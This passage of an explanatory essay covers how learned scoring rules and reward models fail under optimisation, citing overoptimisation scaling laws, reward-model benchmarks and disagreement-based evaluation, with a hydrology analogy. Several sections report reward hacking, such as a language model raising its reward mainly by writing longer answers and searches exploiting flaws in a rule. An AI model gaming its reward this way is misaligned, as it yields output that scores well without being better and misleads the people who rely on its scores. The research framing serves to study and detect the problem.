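The corresponding figure for accepted and rejected papers at ICLR was 74%, so the model lost some accuracy at ICML and NeurIPS but was clearly better than chance. The results for the other three conferences are harder to interpret. "Findings" papers have also passed review, so telling them apart from main-conference papers is a finer distinction than telling accepted papers from rejected ones. Training a model on each conference's own papers would show how much of the drop is due to the change of conference. All six conferences cover machine learning and language processing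 and share many topics, so the test gives little evidence of how the model would rank papers in chemistry or history.

A change of purpose can matter even when the subject stays the same. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) told translation systems who the reader was and what the text was for. With these instructions, scores from a language-model judge rose, while scores from the learned metric xCOMET fell in all five languages. The two scores disagreed on 21% to 50% of translations in informal categories such as conversation and social media posts, but on only about 10% in formal ones. Some reference translations were rather formal, so a translation that suited its reader better could match the reference less closely. People would need to judge the same translations to show which score is right, because the language-model judge may simply have given higher scores for visible signs of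 following the instructions.

### What selection does to a score

When a model picks the highest-scoring of several equally good answers, that answer's lead in score is entirely scoring error. If the answers differ in quality, part of the lead is real. Suppose true quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 answers will then score about 3.5 above the mean, and half of that lead will be real.

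The result is much worse if some candidates score highly because of a flaw in the rule. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 scores 10 this way, although its true quality is −5, and the others are as before.

| Candidates to choose from | Chance that at least one has the trick | Average true quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.3 |

Quality improves slightly and then collapses, while the score keeps rising. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly have detected the flaw, because only about one in 500 random pairs would contain a candidate with the trick, lowering accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

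Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones and checked the result with the large one. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original model's. The true reward R, measured from its starting value, followed these curves:

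Choosing the best of n outputs: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and for the best of n outputs, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, R peaks at 1 when d = 2, or about 150 outputs. By d = 3, or about 22,000 outputs, R has fallen to 0.75. Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before R declined. But the judge was a network, so we can't infer from the experiment where R would peak with human judges.

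More recent work finds the same problem. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a language model against reward models of different sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the language model raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, answer length stayed much more stable and the language model scored higher on a test of chatbot quality that adjusts for style. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers' report on that year's WMT translation contest, warned that the contest's automatic scores might favour systems that use such metrics to choose among their own translations, so human evaluation decided the official ranking.

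### Reward-model benchmarks and results after training

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench 2, which measures how often the reward model gives the best answer the highest score. These benchmarks use a fixed set of answers, but training produces new ones, so a reward model with high accuracy may not produce a better model when used in training.

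Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. They used another reward model as the "ground truth" and compared each reward model's accuracy with how much training with it improved the ground-truth reward. The Spearman correlation was below 0.4 and in some settings negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the exact values mean little. But the results were similar with a different ground truth, with different questions and when a GPT model judged the answers.

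Two smaller sets of results agree. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and found correlations between 0.22 and 0.38 on three benchmarks. On one of these, all the models' accuracies were between 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that a correlation would be hard to detect. A stricter score that also checked the reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 on that benchmark, which is promising if it holds for a wider range of models.

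*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate with results at 0.26 when the reward model picks the best of several answers and at 0.37 after reinforcement learning. Two other benchmarks reached only 0.03 to 0.14. All of these values are consistent with rankings of just six reward models. With six, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to pass a two-sided test at the 5% level, so none of these benchmarks clearly predicts results, and it isn't clear that any is better than the others.

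Shang and colleagues explain that accuracy is a poor guide because an error matters only if it changes what the language model learns to write. If the reward model overrates an answer that the language model almost never writes, or one that still scores below the language model's current average, the error has little effect. They tried a version of accuracy that doesn't penalise a wrong ranking when all the rejected answers score below that average. It usually predicted the results better than plain accuracy did, but still not well.

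Some errors in a reward model can even help training. In one simulation, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the mediocre output is much more likely at the start, training with the true rewards shifts towards it and stalls there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives it −1, training moves straight to the best output.

They found something similar when a language model had to satisfy two requirements at once. In some cases where one requirement was much easier, giving half marks for meeting either requirement led the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct answers led it to learn both. In other cases, half marks worked better. So a rule that ranks finished work correctly is not always the best rule for training. How well it trains a model depends partly on where training starts.

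### Calibrating a simulation against a learned rule

The same risk arises when a scientist uses a learned rule to set the parameters of a simulation. Suppose a hydrologist's software tries 10,000 parameter sets and keeps the one whose flow curve scores highest. That score probably owes a good deal to luck, and if a flaw in the rule gives some poor parameter set a high score, the search may well find that set. One of the policies that Cheng and colleagues printed contains a measure that depends only on the first and last values of a curve, so a search could find a curve that scores perfectly on that measure but is wrong everywhere in between.

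The search can also exploit aspects of a simulation that the experts never saw. If they compared only flow curves, the rule does not penalise a simulation that gets a good curve because it melts far too much snow and evaporates far too much water, so that the two errors cancel. A good curve may have been a reliable sign of sensible physics among the training candidates, but it may no longer be one after calibration, and the simulation could then fail badly in a warmer climate.

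A river model with a dozen parameters probably offers fewer ways to exploit a learned score than a language model does, because its equations limit the curves it can produce. Limiting each parameter to a physically plausible range also helps, much as the penalty on d does in reinforcement learning. Measurements that the rule doesn't use, such as snow cover, can reveal when a good curve comes from bad physics. The score still can't confirm that the calibrated curves are good, so the hydrologist needs new expert judgements of them. Refitting the rule with those judgements added to its training data can correct flaws that the search has exposed, much as OnlineRubrics adds criteria during training. The corrected rule needs testing on curves from a new calibration, because the search may find another flaw.

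### Asking about pairs that divide two criteria

Judgements are expensive, so it makes sense to collect them where they can affect the choice between criteria. Suppose two criteria pick the same candidate in 90% of pairs. An expert's answer on those pairs can't show which criterion is better, because both are right or both are wrong. If experts agree with the first criterion in 70% of the remaining pairs, its overall accuracy is higher by 0.10 × (0.70 − 0.30), or four percentage points. A random sample of 1,000 pairs would include about 100 on which the criteria disagree, so asking only about those pairs provides the same evidence with about 100 judgements instead of 1,000.

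Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, used this idea to rank ten reward models. They rewrote questions from six benchmarks to make them less familiar, took 1,000 of them and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. They rescaled every reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For each two reward models, A and B, they then selected the ten pairs of answers with the largest values of

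| [s_A(a₁) − s_A(a₂)] − [s_B(a₁) − s_B(a₂)] |

where s_A(a₁) is the score that A gives to the first answer. If A scores the answers 0.9 and 0.3 while B scores them 0.4 and 0.7, the value is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Ten reward models form 45 combinations, so this gave 450 pairs, compared with 10,000 for judging every pair of answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged them. On a sample of 200, its choices matched the majority vote of three researchers 94.5% of the time.

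The reward models agreed with the judge on between 24.9% and 91.6% of the pairs that involved them. In each pair, two models disagreed and only one could be right, so the average had to be close to 50%, and it is 49.9%. The figures are therefore not ordinary accuracies, and a model at 24.9% may still be right about most ordinary pairs. The lowest-ranked model does much better on RewardBench 2, so a fixed benchmark may have hidden a weakness on unfamiliar questions.

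Part of the ranking may also reflect the judge's taste. In one published example, both answers correctly explain that lemmings don't commit mass suicide. The reward model chose the shorter answer and the judge chose the longer, more detailed one. The three researchers' agreement makes it less likely that only the judge has this taste, but the researchers could share it.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, September 2026) used disagreements to compare two metrics for search engines, the usual one, nDCG, and a new one meant to replace it. nDCG rewards a search system for putting relevant documents near the top, but it depends on human relevance labels, which many documents lack, and systems often tie. In the new metric, a language model compares documents for the same query, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into scores. Each query's scores have their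 own zero point, so they can't be compared across queries. The language model therefore also checks every document against the same five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the document directly answers the question, and the answers put all the queries on one scale.

To test the metric, 46 paid annotators graded documents from the top five results of two search systems, without knowing which system had found which document. In most of the 311 comparisons, the new and old metrics favoured different systems, and the rest served as controls. The researchers used the grades to infer which system each annotator favoured, then took the majority of three annotators. Exactly one metric agreed with the majority in 185 comparisons, and in 134 of these (72.4%) it was the new one. Chance would give about 53%, because the old metric rated the two systems equal more often, and a tie couldn't count as agreement.

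The new metric's larger leads were also more reliable. Annotators agreed with it 96.8% of the time when it put one system ahead by at least 0.20, but only 47.2% of the time when the lead was below 0.02, so leads that small are best treated as ties. The old metric matched the annotators only 53.1% of the time even when its lead was 0.20 or more. That figure is unfairly low as a measure of the old metric's general accuracy, because most of the contests were chosen for being disputed.

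The annotators' questions resembled the new metric's criteria by design, which may have helped it. The researchers also worked at Cohere, which sells two of the 14 systems in the study. Official relevance grades from a separate project provide a more independent check. They showed a significant difference in 14 of the 91 pairs of systems for one year and 37 for another, and the new metric scored the same system higher in each of those pairs.

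Judging only the pairs on which the two criteria disagree can't show how good either is overall, since both could be wrong where they agree. Annotators should therefore also judge some pairs on which the criteria agree, as in the search study.

Calibration can supply the hydrologist's disputed pairs. On each of 50 rivers, the software could tune the simulation twice, once to minimise RMSE and once to maximise the learned rule's score. Unless the two results tie, each criterion will rank its own simulation first, so every river gives a pair on which they disagree. Experts would then compare the two curves for a period that neither calibration used, without knowing which was which. If they preferred the learned rule's simulation on 35 of the 50 rivers, the true share could be from about 56% to 81%, which would be reasonable evidence that the rule is better than RMSE for calibration. This comparison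 would also test the rule on optimised candidates, which a test on the original pairs can't do.
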